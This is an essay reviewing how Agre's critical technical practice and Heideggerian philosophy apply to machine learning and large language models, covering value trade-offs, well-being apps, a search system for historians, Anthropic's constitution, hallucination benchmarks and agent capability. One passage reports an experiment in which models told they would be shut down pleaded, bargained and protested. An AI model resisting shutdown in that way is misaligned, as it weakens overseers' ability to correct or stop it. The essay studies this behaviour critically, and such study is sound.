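Agre wrote for people who programmed their ideas about human activity directly into a machine. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples, and the designer's ideas enter less visibly, through the choice of data, the form of the model and the measure of success. A researcher practicing Agre's kind of criticism in machine learning has to find a mistaken assumption in one of those choices and change it.

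Few people have taken up Agre's call for a critical technical practice. *Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021) concluded that the call had "largely languished" for two decades, surviving mostly in design and human–computer interaction. Many papers still cite Agre, often without applying his approach. For example, *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (Zhu, Mah and Cho, 2026) lists critical technical practice beside feminist and other research programs, then reports interviews with 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners that could have gone the same way without Agre's work.

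Berry (2025), in *AI Sprints*, makes more use of Agre, who used the word "capture" for the way a computer system imposes a structure on an activity in order to record it. Berry applies this to a researcher who asks a language model to sort interviews about insecure jobs into themes. The model may offer "wellbeing" and "work-life balance", which sound sensible but may come from the management literature in its training data, and the researcher then loses sight of questions about power. This warning is useful to the researcher but does not change the model.

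Besides Malik and Malik's, three works discuss the proposal at length: *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), *The Centers and Margins of Modeling Humans in Well-being Technologies* (Zhu, Sanches and colleagues, 2025), and *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026).

| Work | Philosophy | Where it enters | What changed | Basis for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
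| Dobbe and colleagues | Ruth Chang on hard choices, theories of vagueness, cybernetics | Every stage of development | No system; a framework for developers | Argument |
| Malik and Malik | Paulo Freire on critical consciousness, the ethics of care | The education of technical people | No system; advice to teachers and practitioners | Published accounts by people who changed their minds |
| Zhu and colleagues | Karen Barad's agential realism | The decision about what to model | No system; proposals for different models | The authors' experience as users and developers |
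| Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann | The theory of historical method | Search and evaluation | A working search system | Counts and scores of what it found |

### Choices that one number cannot rank

Dobbe and colleagues admire Agre but think much of AI has moved beyond the criticisms he and Dreyfus made. They write that reinforcement learning already reflects Dreyfus's view of intelligence as something an agent develops by coping with its surroundings. This gives reinforcement learning too much credit, since designers normally fix the agent's senses, actions and rewards in advance, and Dreyfus had faulted Pengi on similar grounds. Dobbe and colleagues, however, are more concerned with how to make computers serve human values.

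They take their main idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose a developer can build a system that protects privacy well or one that catches more errors, and neither seems better. If the two were equal, making one slightly cheaper would make it the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal.

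A system trained to maximize a single objective gives every outcome a number. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the objective cannot express parity, where neither option is better and they are not equal. A programmer who decides how much weight to give privacy has made the hard choice, perhaps without noticing. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to recognize such choices and involve the people affected.

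They find the same difficulty in preference learning, in which a machine infers what people want from their behavior. They compare its advocates to philosophers who believe that some exact number of grains turns sand into a heap, even if nobody knows the number. On that view, a complete ranking of people's preferences exists and the machine only has to discover it. If some options are on a par, more observation won't produce that ranking.

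Their framework identifies a dilemma at each of four stages. The last column gives an example of each dilemma, using a city that wants its cameras to recognize faces.

| Stage | Dilemma | Question for the city |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Hear everyone affected, or reach a decision | Do people who merely walk past the cameras get a say? |
| Choosing what to model | Leave out something important, or include something that should stay out | Should the system estimate a person's age? |
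| Training and testing | Meet the specification, or work well in practice | Does accuracy on test photographs carry over to a dark street? |
| Running the system | Let people leave, or let them change it | Can residents opt out, and does anyone act on complaints? |

Dobbe and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework and do not apply it to a project. They could have developed it further using existing engineering methods that keep several objectives separate and return every option that no other option beats on all of them. A developer could show residents these options and count how often they reject the one a single score would have picked. This would make the philosophical claim about parity a technical matter in Agre's sense.

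### Why some engineers become critics

Malik and Malik write about an earlier step, when a technical person begins to doubt the field's methods. Besides Agre, they discuss Kentaro Toyama and Phil Rogaway. Toyama oversaw at least ten educational technology projects for Microsoft in India and found that technology never made up for a lack of good teachers. Rogaway, a cryptographer, decided in 2013 that Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance showed a colossal failure of his field. Most of his colleagues did not think the disclosures had anything to do with them.

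To explain such changes, Malik and Malik draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire and on Jack Mezirow, who studied women returning to college in mid-life. Mezirow described ten stages, beginning with a disorienting dilemma and ending with a life rebuilt around the new outlook. At the fourth stage, people recognize that others have gone through a similar change. Malik and Malik find this stage missing from all three engineers' accounts, and they suggest that the lack of a community may help explain why critical technical practice did not spread. They also wonder whether Agre's essay made clear what the practice consists of. His book partly answers this by describing a cycle of diagnosis and revision, but they work from the essay.

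They think Agre's awakening may have been incomplete. He learned to respect the humanities and social sciences, but these are also the knowledge of an elite, and he wrote little about what people learn from experience, as social workers do. They still advise disillusioned engineers to stay, because engineers can put criticisms in terms their colleagues will understand.

Three published accounts are thin evidence for a theory of how engineers change. Malik and Malik acknowledge that the accounts do not explain what made their authors different from peers who saw the same things. A comparison with those peers would help explain this. Malik and Malik also leave open what technical work based on an ethics of care would look like.

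### Models of the body

Agre thought that every technical vocabulary has a center, the things it describes easily, and margins, the things it neglects. Zhu and colleagues look for both in three well-being technologies. They take their philosophy from Karen Barad, a physicist and theorist who holds that a measuring apparatus helps produce the object it measures by drawing the boundary between that object and everything else. On this view, an app that tracks menstruation helps create the "normal cycle" it appears to report.

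The period-tracking app Clue bases its predictions on a user's last 12 cycles. Its makers suggest that people whose cycles vary turn the predictions off, and they recommend leaving irregular cycles out of the data. But in a data set of 1.6 million cycles from 267,209 people, 22 percent of the people had irregular cycles. Zhu and colleagues argue that collecting more data from these people would shift the averages but leave regularity as the standard. They would rather group cycles in several ways and let users explore what is associated with the differences. That might suit someone who is curious about her body, but someone planning a trip still wants a predicted date, or a range of dates that reflects the uncertainty.

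One author also wore an Oura ring for six months and kept a diary. The ring's "readiness score" compares measurements from the last 14 days with a two-month trend and gives the latest days more weight. The score often missed the author's repeated bouts of dizziness, nausea and chest pain, which each lasted five to seven days. Once, after a change in body temperature, the app suggested its rest mode even though the score was high. The author used rest mode for two days, then switched back while still feeling unwell because the score looked good. One diary cannot show how common this is, but the ring's makers could check whether averaging hides short illnesses.

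The third case is the closest to Agre's procedure, because the critic had helped build the system. Jichen Zhu's team designed a fitness app that learned whether each user was more motivated by seeing people who were more active or less active, then showed the user more people of that kind. It used a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and gradually favors those that work best. Zhu later saw that this design assumed a user's preference would stay the same when the mix of people shown changed. A user might enjoy occasionally seeing someone less active but lose interest when everyone is less active. The team had also chosen among bandit methods by testing them on simulated users built from records of daily steps, so they learned little about how real people would react to the app.

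Zhu and colleagues suggest modeling the social environment as a second learning agent that influences the user and responds to them. Engineers already have a simpler remedy, a bandit that gives old data less weight so it can follow a changing preference. It would not, however, represent the app itself as a cause of the change. Building both and comparing them would show whether Barad's idea improves the design, but no one has done this yet, so the case offers only a plausible diagnosis so far.

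### A search system for historians

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann did build the repair. They began with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages similar to a user's question and gives them to a language model to write an answer. To measure similarity, the program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with related meanings have similar lists. Designers usually assume that the most similar passages are the most relevant.

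Historians have reason to doubt this. The nineteenth-century historian Johann Gustav Droysen separated finding sources from interpreting them, while the standard system combines the two. Thomas Welskopp, a more recent theorist of history, held that historical understanding requires tracing connections across time, which is impossible if most of the sources come from one decade.

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann tested for this problem using 102,189 articles that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published between 1950 and 1979. They used each decade's vocabulary to search for articles about computers and examined the 50 most similar passages. Searching with 1970s terms, such as "Computer" and "Minicomputer", returned nothing from the 1950s, when writers often called computers "electronic brains". Combining the terms from all three decades helped, but only 4.2 percent of the results came from 1950–1954,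 which account for 10.9 percent of the collection.

Some of this behavior is correct, since nobody was writing about minicomputers in 1950. It becomes a fault when the user wants to know how people first talked about such machines. Historical theory helped identify a failure that engineers can count.

To solve this, they divided the thirty years into windows and took the same number of passages from each. With six windows and 20 passages per window, the historian gets 120 passages spread evenly over the period. The articles this added were less similar to the query than those it replaced, with an average similarity of 0.703 against 0.753. The design guarantees the even spread, so the spread is not evidence of success and does not show whether the added articles are worth reading.

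To help answer it, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had a language model score each passage against criteria the historian had written, giving its reasons first. They tried this on 120 passages from readers' letters about automation. The scores were only weakly related to similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.275, where 1 would mean the same order. For example, a 1956 item in which workers shouted that the "rationalizers" must go had low similarity but scored 9 out of 10. They caution that the model's score is another judgment, not the truth.

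Four models put 30 letters in almost the same order, but one never gave a score below 5, so a rule such as "keep everything that scores 7 or more" would produce different collections depending on the model. Although the models largely agree on the order, they could share a mistake, and the tests did not compare their scores with those of a group of historians.

Language models made a mistake of this kind when they interpreted selected letters, taking "Rationalisierung" to mean automation or unemployment caused by technology. To readers in the 1950s, the word also recalled the rationalization movement of the Weimar years. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had kept present-day vocabulary from dominating the search, but the models' interpretations reintroduced present-day meanings. Agre had a similar problem when RA's names for blocks returned in Pengi as markers. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann responded by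 labeling the interpretations as proposals, which the historian has to check against the sources.

This is the clearest recent example of Agre's cycle, although the language models did not change. The philosophy works as a constraint that historians can adjust by resizing the windows or turning them off when balance does not matter. The technique, which statisticians call stratified sampling, could have come from elsewhere, but the philosophy gave the designers a reason to want it. Historians have not yet tried the system in a formal user study, so nobody knows whether the extra steps help them or just slow them down.

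Philosophy can also supply reasons for techniques already in use. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) derives several established habits from one theory of knowledge, including temporal validation, which means testing a model on data from a later period than its training data. The theory did not lead practitioners to temporal validation, but it may help them resist pressure to skip it.

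### What replaced Heidegger

None of the four works builds on Heidegger. His influence is mainly second-hand. In *Ontologies in Design*, for example, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) reach him through Winograd and Flores. Haghighi and colleagues examined the assumptions behind chatbots' answers and found that asking for a tree in Persian, or as someone from Iran, still produced a lone trunk without roots. They concluded that more varied training data would not be enough, because variety already in the data stayed hidden. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about irregular cycles.

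The word "breakdown" is also still in use, but its meaning has changed. In Heidegger's example, a builder notices that the hammer has failed. In the newer sense, the Oura ring wearer experienced a breakdown on noticing that the score did not match how they felt, even though the ring was still working.

The newer philosophies are mostly about whom a system serves and who decides, which matters more now that these systems affect millions of people. But this change makes Agre's program harder to carry out, because the errors may be harder to see. While a false idea about how people act may cause a robot to drop a block, a narrow idea about whose body is normal may cause no visible failure, because the designers chose the measure of success with the same idea in mind. Critics then have to change the measure first, as Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann did when they counted sources by period.

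### Philosophers on the staff

Some philosophers now work at the companies that build the largest models. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, is the main author of the constitution that the company published in January 2026 to describe the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote substantial parts of it. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024 and relies more on ranking whose instructions take priority.

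These documents affect the technology more deeply than anything in the four works above. In Anthropic's original method, as Haghighi and colleagues describe it, a model criticizes its own answer using a written principle and then revises it. The revised answers become training examples, so changing a sentence of the principles can change the training data and therefore the model.

The constitution's authority comes from Anthropic, which gives it precedence over other guidelines that conflict with it, and not from a philosopher. Askell and her co-authors adopt no ethical theory and use words such as "good" in their ordinary sense. The philosophy is also not exogenous, in Agre's term, because the people who train the models have accepted it as part of their work.

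Parts of the document are constraints. It forbids a few things outright, such as serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, and sets a high standard of honesty. Engineers can test for both and are free to choose how to meet them.

For most other matters, the authors prefer judgment to rules, for two reasons. The first, which Dreyfus gave about cooks, is that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. The second is that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, may learn the broader lesson that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This second reason turns an old question in ethics into a claim about how neural networks generalize, which an experiment could disprove.

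Anthropic had already run a related experiment in 2023, when Sandipan Kundu and colleagues, including Askell, trained models on little more than the principle of doing what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized well enough to avoid expressing a desire for power, which the principle did not mention. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. This experiment comes close to what Agre meant by treating philosophy as a technical matter, since its results bear on both how to train a model and how much a general principle can do.

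It covers only part of what Agre wanted, because he also expected practitioners to question the aims and assumptions of their own field. The constitution does some of this when it concedes that a wiser civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Revising the training data could not answer that criticism.

Dobbe and colleagues would also ask who chose the values. Anthropic tried involving the public in 2023, when it invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles and trained a model on the result. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on language and mathematics. For the 2026 constitution, the company went back to having its staff write the text, and they asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments.

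## Heideggerian readings of large language models

A few researchers have gone back to Heidegger to explain what large language models get wrong, while Anthropic's philosophers write principles for training such models. Some of the researchers' arguments depend on how a model produces text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then uses a method called attention to update each token's list based on the tokens that came earlier. In "The hammer broke, so the builder fixed it", the model compares "it" with each earlier word and gives each comparison a score. Suppose "hammer" scores 2 and "builder" scores 0, and ignore the other words. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, here e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 for "hammer" and 0.12 for "builder". The new list for "it" therefore draws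 mostly on "hammer". After many rounds of this, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words people wrote more probable. Developers then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that automatic checks score highly.

### False statements and the missing world

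In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that the transformer architecture causes hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that models sometimes produce. In Heidegger's example, a hammer makes sense through its connections with nails, boards and a task. They think models write so well because attention imitates this web of connections. But a model connects tokens only to other tokens. People live through time, have moods and care how things turn out, which rules out many continuations before they consider them. The model has no such constraints and must keep adding tokens, so it writes something that sounds right.

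For example, if a user asks how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy, a model may explain the influence at length, even though it would give the correct dates if asked when each man lived. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the latest models are less likely to make this mistake. They credit the improvement to "scaffolding", such as added search tools and further training, which they think hides the problem without removing it.

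Ackermann and Emanuilov predict specific failures from the features of human existence that Heidegger describes and models lack. A model should make anachronisms because it lacks lived time, put objects to absurd uses because it lacks a practical grasp of things, and lose the tone of a sad scene because it lacks moods. Engineers already knew of such mistakes. The new prediction is that errors cluster in these areas and that more data and training cannot eliminate them. Someone could test the clustering by comparing a model's error rate on questions about time, mood and the use of things with its rate on equally hard questions about other subjects. Ackermann and Emanuilov propose benchmarks for each area but did not run them.

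Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence includes seven short completions by GPT-4. In one, the prompt places the flashlight in the drawer and the batteries on the shelf, but the completion places the flashlight on the shelf. In another, a man who has forgotten his umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast calls for heavy rain. They do not report how often GPT-4 made such mistakes. They also call it socially inappropriate that John meets Sarah at a train station and gives her an assignment she requested by email, but this is hardly a mistake, since John may simply be her colleague.

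Ackermann and Emanuilov also told twelve models that they were about to be shut down, ten times under each of three conditions. One prompt was neutral, one began with a fictional history of the model's reasoning, and one began by reminding the model that it had no self or goals. A program scored the replies for pleading, bargaining and protest. Ten of the twelve models used more such language after the fictional history, and most used less after the reminder. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the models were continuing human talk about survival, not expressing a wish to live. This may be true, but anyone who thinks models continue the text they are given would expect the same results without drawing on Heidegger.

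For future models, they recommend training that rewards withholding an answer, and designs with built-in constraints such as the order of events. They think current models have no option to abstain, but they confuse adding a token with answering the question. "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, so a model can decline to answer if its training makes those tokens probable enough.

### How often models guess

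The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) built a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that measures how often models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In the fall of 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) and 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

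Both models lack a lived world, so this lack cannot explain why one guesses almost 15 times as often as the other. Greater knowledge does not explain why Argon guesses less, either. The table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 questions. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and the October figures from an updated version of the test.

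| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 630 | 189 | 181 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 480 | 21 | 499 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 580 | 46 | 374 |

Argon's rate was 15 percent on the September version, so the exact figures depend on the version of the test. But models differ widely on both versions, and a company can change its models' behavior quickly. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent with GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this did not reduce accuracy.

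Artificial Analysis explains guessing more simply, by the fact that most tests do not penalize wrong answers. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it always beats declining to answer. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half. Developers can see from this explanation what to change, and it can account for differences between models trained with different rewards.

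Argon does sometimes guess, as Ackermann and Emanuilov could point out, but so do people, who have a lived world. They could also reply that scaffolding reduces factual errors but leaves failures of mood or tone. However, their own examples include invented facts about Marie Curie, so the test bears on part of their theory. At most, the missing world explains why a model is able to guess, not why it guesses when other models do not. The results do support their advice to reward withholding, since models can evidently withhold answers without a lived world.

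### Words as objects

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, the data scientist Shakeri (2026) interprets attention in nearly the opposite way to Ackermann and Emanuilov, who see it as an imitation of the web in which a hammer makes sense. Shakeri holds that attention treats words only as present-at-hand, as objects with measurable properties. The score for two tokens is a dot product, calculated by multiplying matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Softmax then puts every kind of importance on a single scale. Shakeri compares this to the way technology, in Heidegger's later writing, forces things to present themselves in a form that people can calculate.

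The equations fit both interpretations, so they give little reason to prefer either one. Shakeri also follows Heidegger in saying that machines have no world. If so, words do not show up for a model at all, as present-at-hand or otherwise. Shakeri avoids the contradiction by calling the comparison an interpretive mapping, not an identity, but this makes it harder to derive anything testable from the comparison.

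Some of Shakeri's examples redescribe failures that engineers already understand. Suppose half of all cyclists pass a tree two meters to the left and half pass it two meters to the right. A program trained to minimize the average squared error will predict that they ride into the trunk. That prediction is always off by two meters, so its average squared error is 4. Predicting "left" is exactly right half the time and off by four meters the other half, for an average of 8. Shakeri compares this to Heidegger's claim that public opinion reduces different possibilities to an average. Engineers have long had models that predict both routes, as Shakeri acknowledges, and a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each. Shakeri replies that such methods improve the calculation but don't address whether calculation is appropriate.

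Shakeri's more ambitious claim is that a machine cannot ask this question itself, because it will not die and so has nothing at stake. "Unless a model can rot, it cannot care," Shakeri writes. One example is a medical program that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. Shakeri says this account diagnoses what kind of thing the program is and does not replace the ordinary causal explanation, which is that its designers gave it the wrong goal. The account therefore predicts no failures that the ordinary explanation doesn't already cover. A current language model can also list good objections to rationing care by cost. Shakeri could answer that the model does not mean them, but that answer no longer predicts what the model will fail to do.

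Shakeri recommends that people treat AI as ready-to-hand equipment, leave irreversible decisions to someone who will live with the consequences, and teach data science students to recognize when they should not optimize, but does not propose a new kind of model. Nobody has tested whether such teaching changes what students build. The advice about equipment conflicts with the advice about decisions. A hammer is ready-to-hand when its user hardly notices it, but someone responsible for a decision has to notice when the software might be wrong. A hammer also needs someone to wield it, so the comparison fits even less well when an agent works for hours without supervision.

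### Joint interpretation

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, discusses people who use language models to interpret laws, scriptures and other texts. He draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Heidegger held that interpreters always begin with expectations and concepts they already have. His student Hans-Georg Gadamer called this background a horizon and thought that people come to understand a text through dialogue between its horizon and their own. In Razeghi's view, models have no such horizon, so their outputs are only candidate readings until a person takes responsibility for one.

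Razeghi calls it "interpretive misplacement" when people treat a fluent answer as settled without knowing which sources and values it depends on or what other readings are defensible. To prevent this, he proposes a five-step procedure for decisions that are important or hard to reverse. The example in the table is a housing office deciding whether a rule that protects "tenants" covers lodgers.

| Step | In the housing office |
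|---|---|
| Collect several readings | A tenant is anyone who pays rent, or only someone with a lease |
| Record the values and assumptions behind each | One reading favors protection, the other predictability |
| Compare the readings with the evidence | The model quotes passages that support each |
| Choose one and keep the disagreement on record | The office protects lodgers and notes its lawyer's objection |
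| Name the person who decided | The director signs and says what would reopen the question |

He also wants each system to have an "artificial horizon", a written specification of the sources, limits and values that govern its answers. Users could see and challenge it, and the system would log every change. Developers could build this with existing search tools and instructions to the model. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's system for historians does something similar when it labels a model's interpretations as proposals.

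Part of the problem is familiar, and Razeghi himself connects it to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. He argues more specifically that an answer can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a legal summary might correctly report what a court decided but omit the dissenting judges' reasons. A test like Artificial Analysis's would not detect this, because it only checks facts. Hermeneutics therefore gives designers a requirement they might otherwise miss and leaves them to choose how to meet it.

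Razeghi's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. To test the procedure, researchers could give some caseworkers an ordinary assistant and others the five-step version, then ask everyone for the best argument against their own decision. They should also record how long each decision took. Like The Coordinator, the procedure makes people stop and write down what they would usually leave implicit, and they may start filling in the record without thinking.

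### When a method judged mistaken works

These readings focus on what language models get wrong, but models now succeed at many things. Programmers give them whole software tasks, and a typical agent writes a plan, edits files, runs tests and revises the plan. The evaluation group METR measures such agents by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip explains that researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on those times, and find the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. AI advanced so quickly that METR needed longer ones, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

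Dreyfus's forecasts about digital computers left little room for such agents. One can argue that their success also refutes his diagnosis, because a diagnosis of a failure is wrong if the failure disappears while its supposed cause remains. Language models still have no body, no moods and nothing to lose, yet an agent repairing a large program can find the few files that matter among thousands. This is the problem of relevance, which Dreyfus used as his test in 2007. If the idea behind these agents is false, their success also undermines Agre's premise that false ideas show up as impasses. Shakeri grants the engineering success and asks instead what a machine is doing when it performs a task, but Dreyfus's diagnosis then no longer explains a failure, as it was originally meant to do.

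A defender can use the same rule about causes. The philosophers mainly attacked the attempt to write down the facts and rules behind intelligent action, and language models do not depend on such rules. Nobody told the models how to judge which file matters. They learned from what millions of people wrote about situations they cared about, so the models' judgment of relevance comes, in a sense, from beings with bodies and concerns. On this view, AI succeeded after researchers stopped making the mistake Dreyfus identified.

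The agents' plans also differ from STRIPS plans, which specified exact conditions and effects for every step. An agent may write "find out why the login test fails, then fix it", and has to work out what each step involves when it reaches it. Agre and Chapman described people's use of plans in much the same way, as communications that the person following them has to interpret. The fact that agents write plans is therefore not evidence for the older theory of planning.

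Software is also an unusually helpful environment for an agent. Error messages help locate faults, tests show whether a repair worked, and saved versions let the agent undo mistakes. Programmers created these aids for one another, and Agre and Horswill's lifeworld analysis implies that they should make the agent's task easier. Easily checked answers also make training easier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Most jobs also require an agent to succeed more than half the time.

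In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is further material for the defense, because it sounds like a machine that lacks a sense of what matters to people. But he adds, "We thought those days were behind us," which implies that earlier models did better. As with guessing, a lack that all models share cannot explain why one is worse than another.

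Defenders also cannot assume that language models will remain unable to act in the physical world. Artificial Analysis has begun testing how well the models understand, plan and act in the real world, and reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can perform most of the basic tasks in the first version of the test.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims:

| Claim | What the agents' success implies |
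|---|---|
| People usually act without consulting an explicit model of their surroundings | Nothing, because the claim is about people |
| A program made of handwritten facts and rules cannot find what is relevant in everyday life | Little, because these agents learned to do it another way |
| A machine without a body or concerns cannot find what is relevant | The claim is false for a wide range of tasks |
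| Nothing matters to such a machine, so it does not really understand | Nothing, unless someone derives a specific failure from the claim |

The third claim is part of the diagnosis, so the error is not only in the forecast. Dreyfus relied on that claim in 2007 when he concluded that a program would need a detailed model of a body like ours. The other three claims remain open, and the first matters even to people who are happy with the technology. If an agent does well by writing a list of steps and following it, a manager should not conclude that employees work that way.

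The idea that models borrow their sense of relevance could be tested better than any of the three readings has been so far. If it is right, an agent should do worse than a person in a workplace whose customs nobody has written down. Researchers could let a new employee and an agent observe the same workshop for a week, then ask each to handle an interruption new to both. The agent might fail only because it had too little experience of workshops, so the researchers would also have to test one trained on recordings from many other workshops. If that agent did as well as the employee, defenders would have to give up the claim that such judgment requires a life among people.
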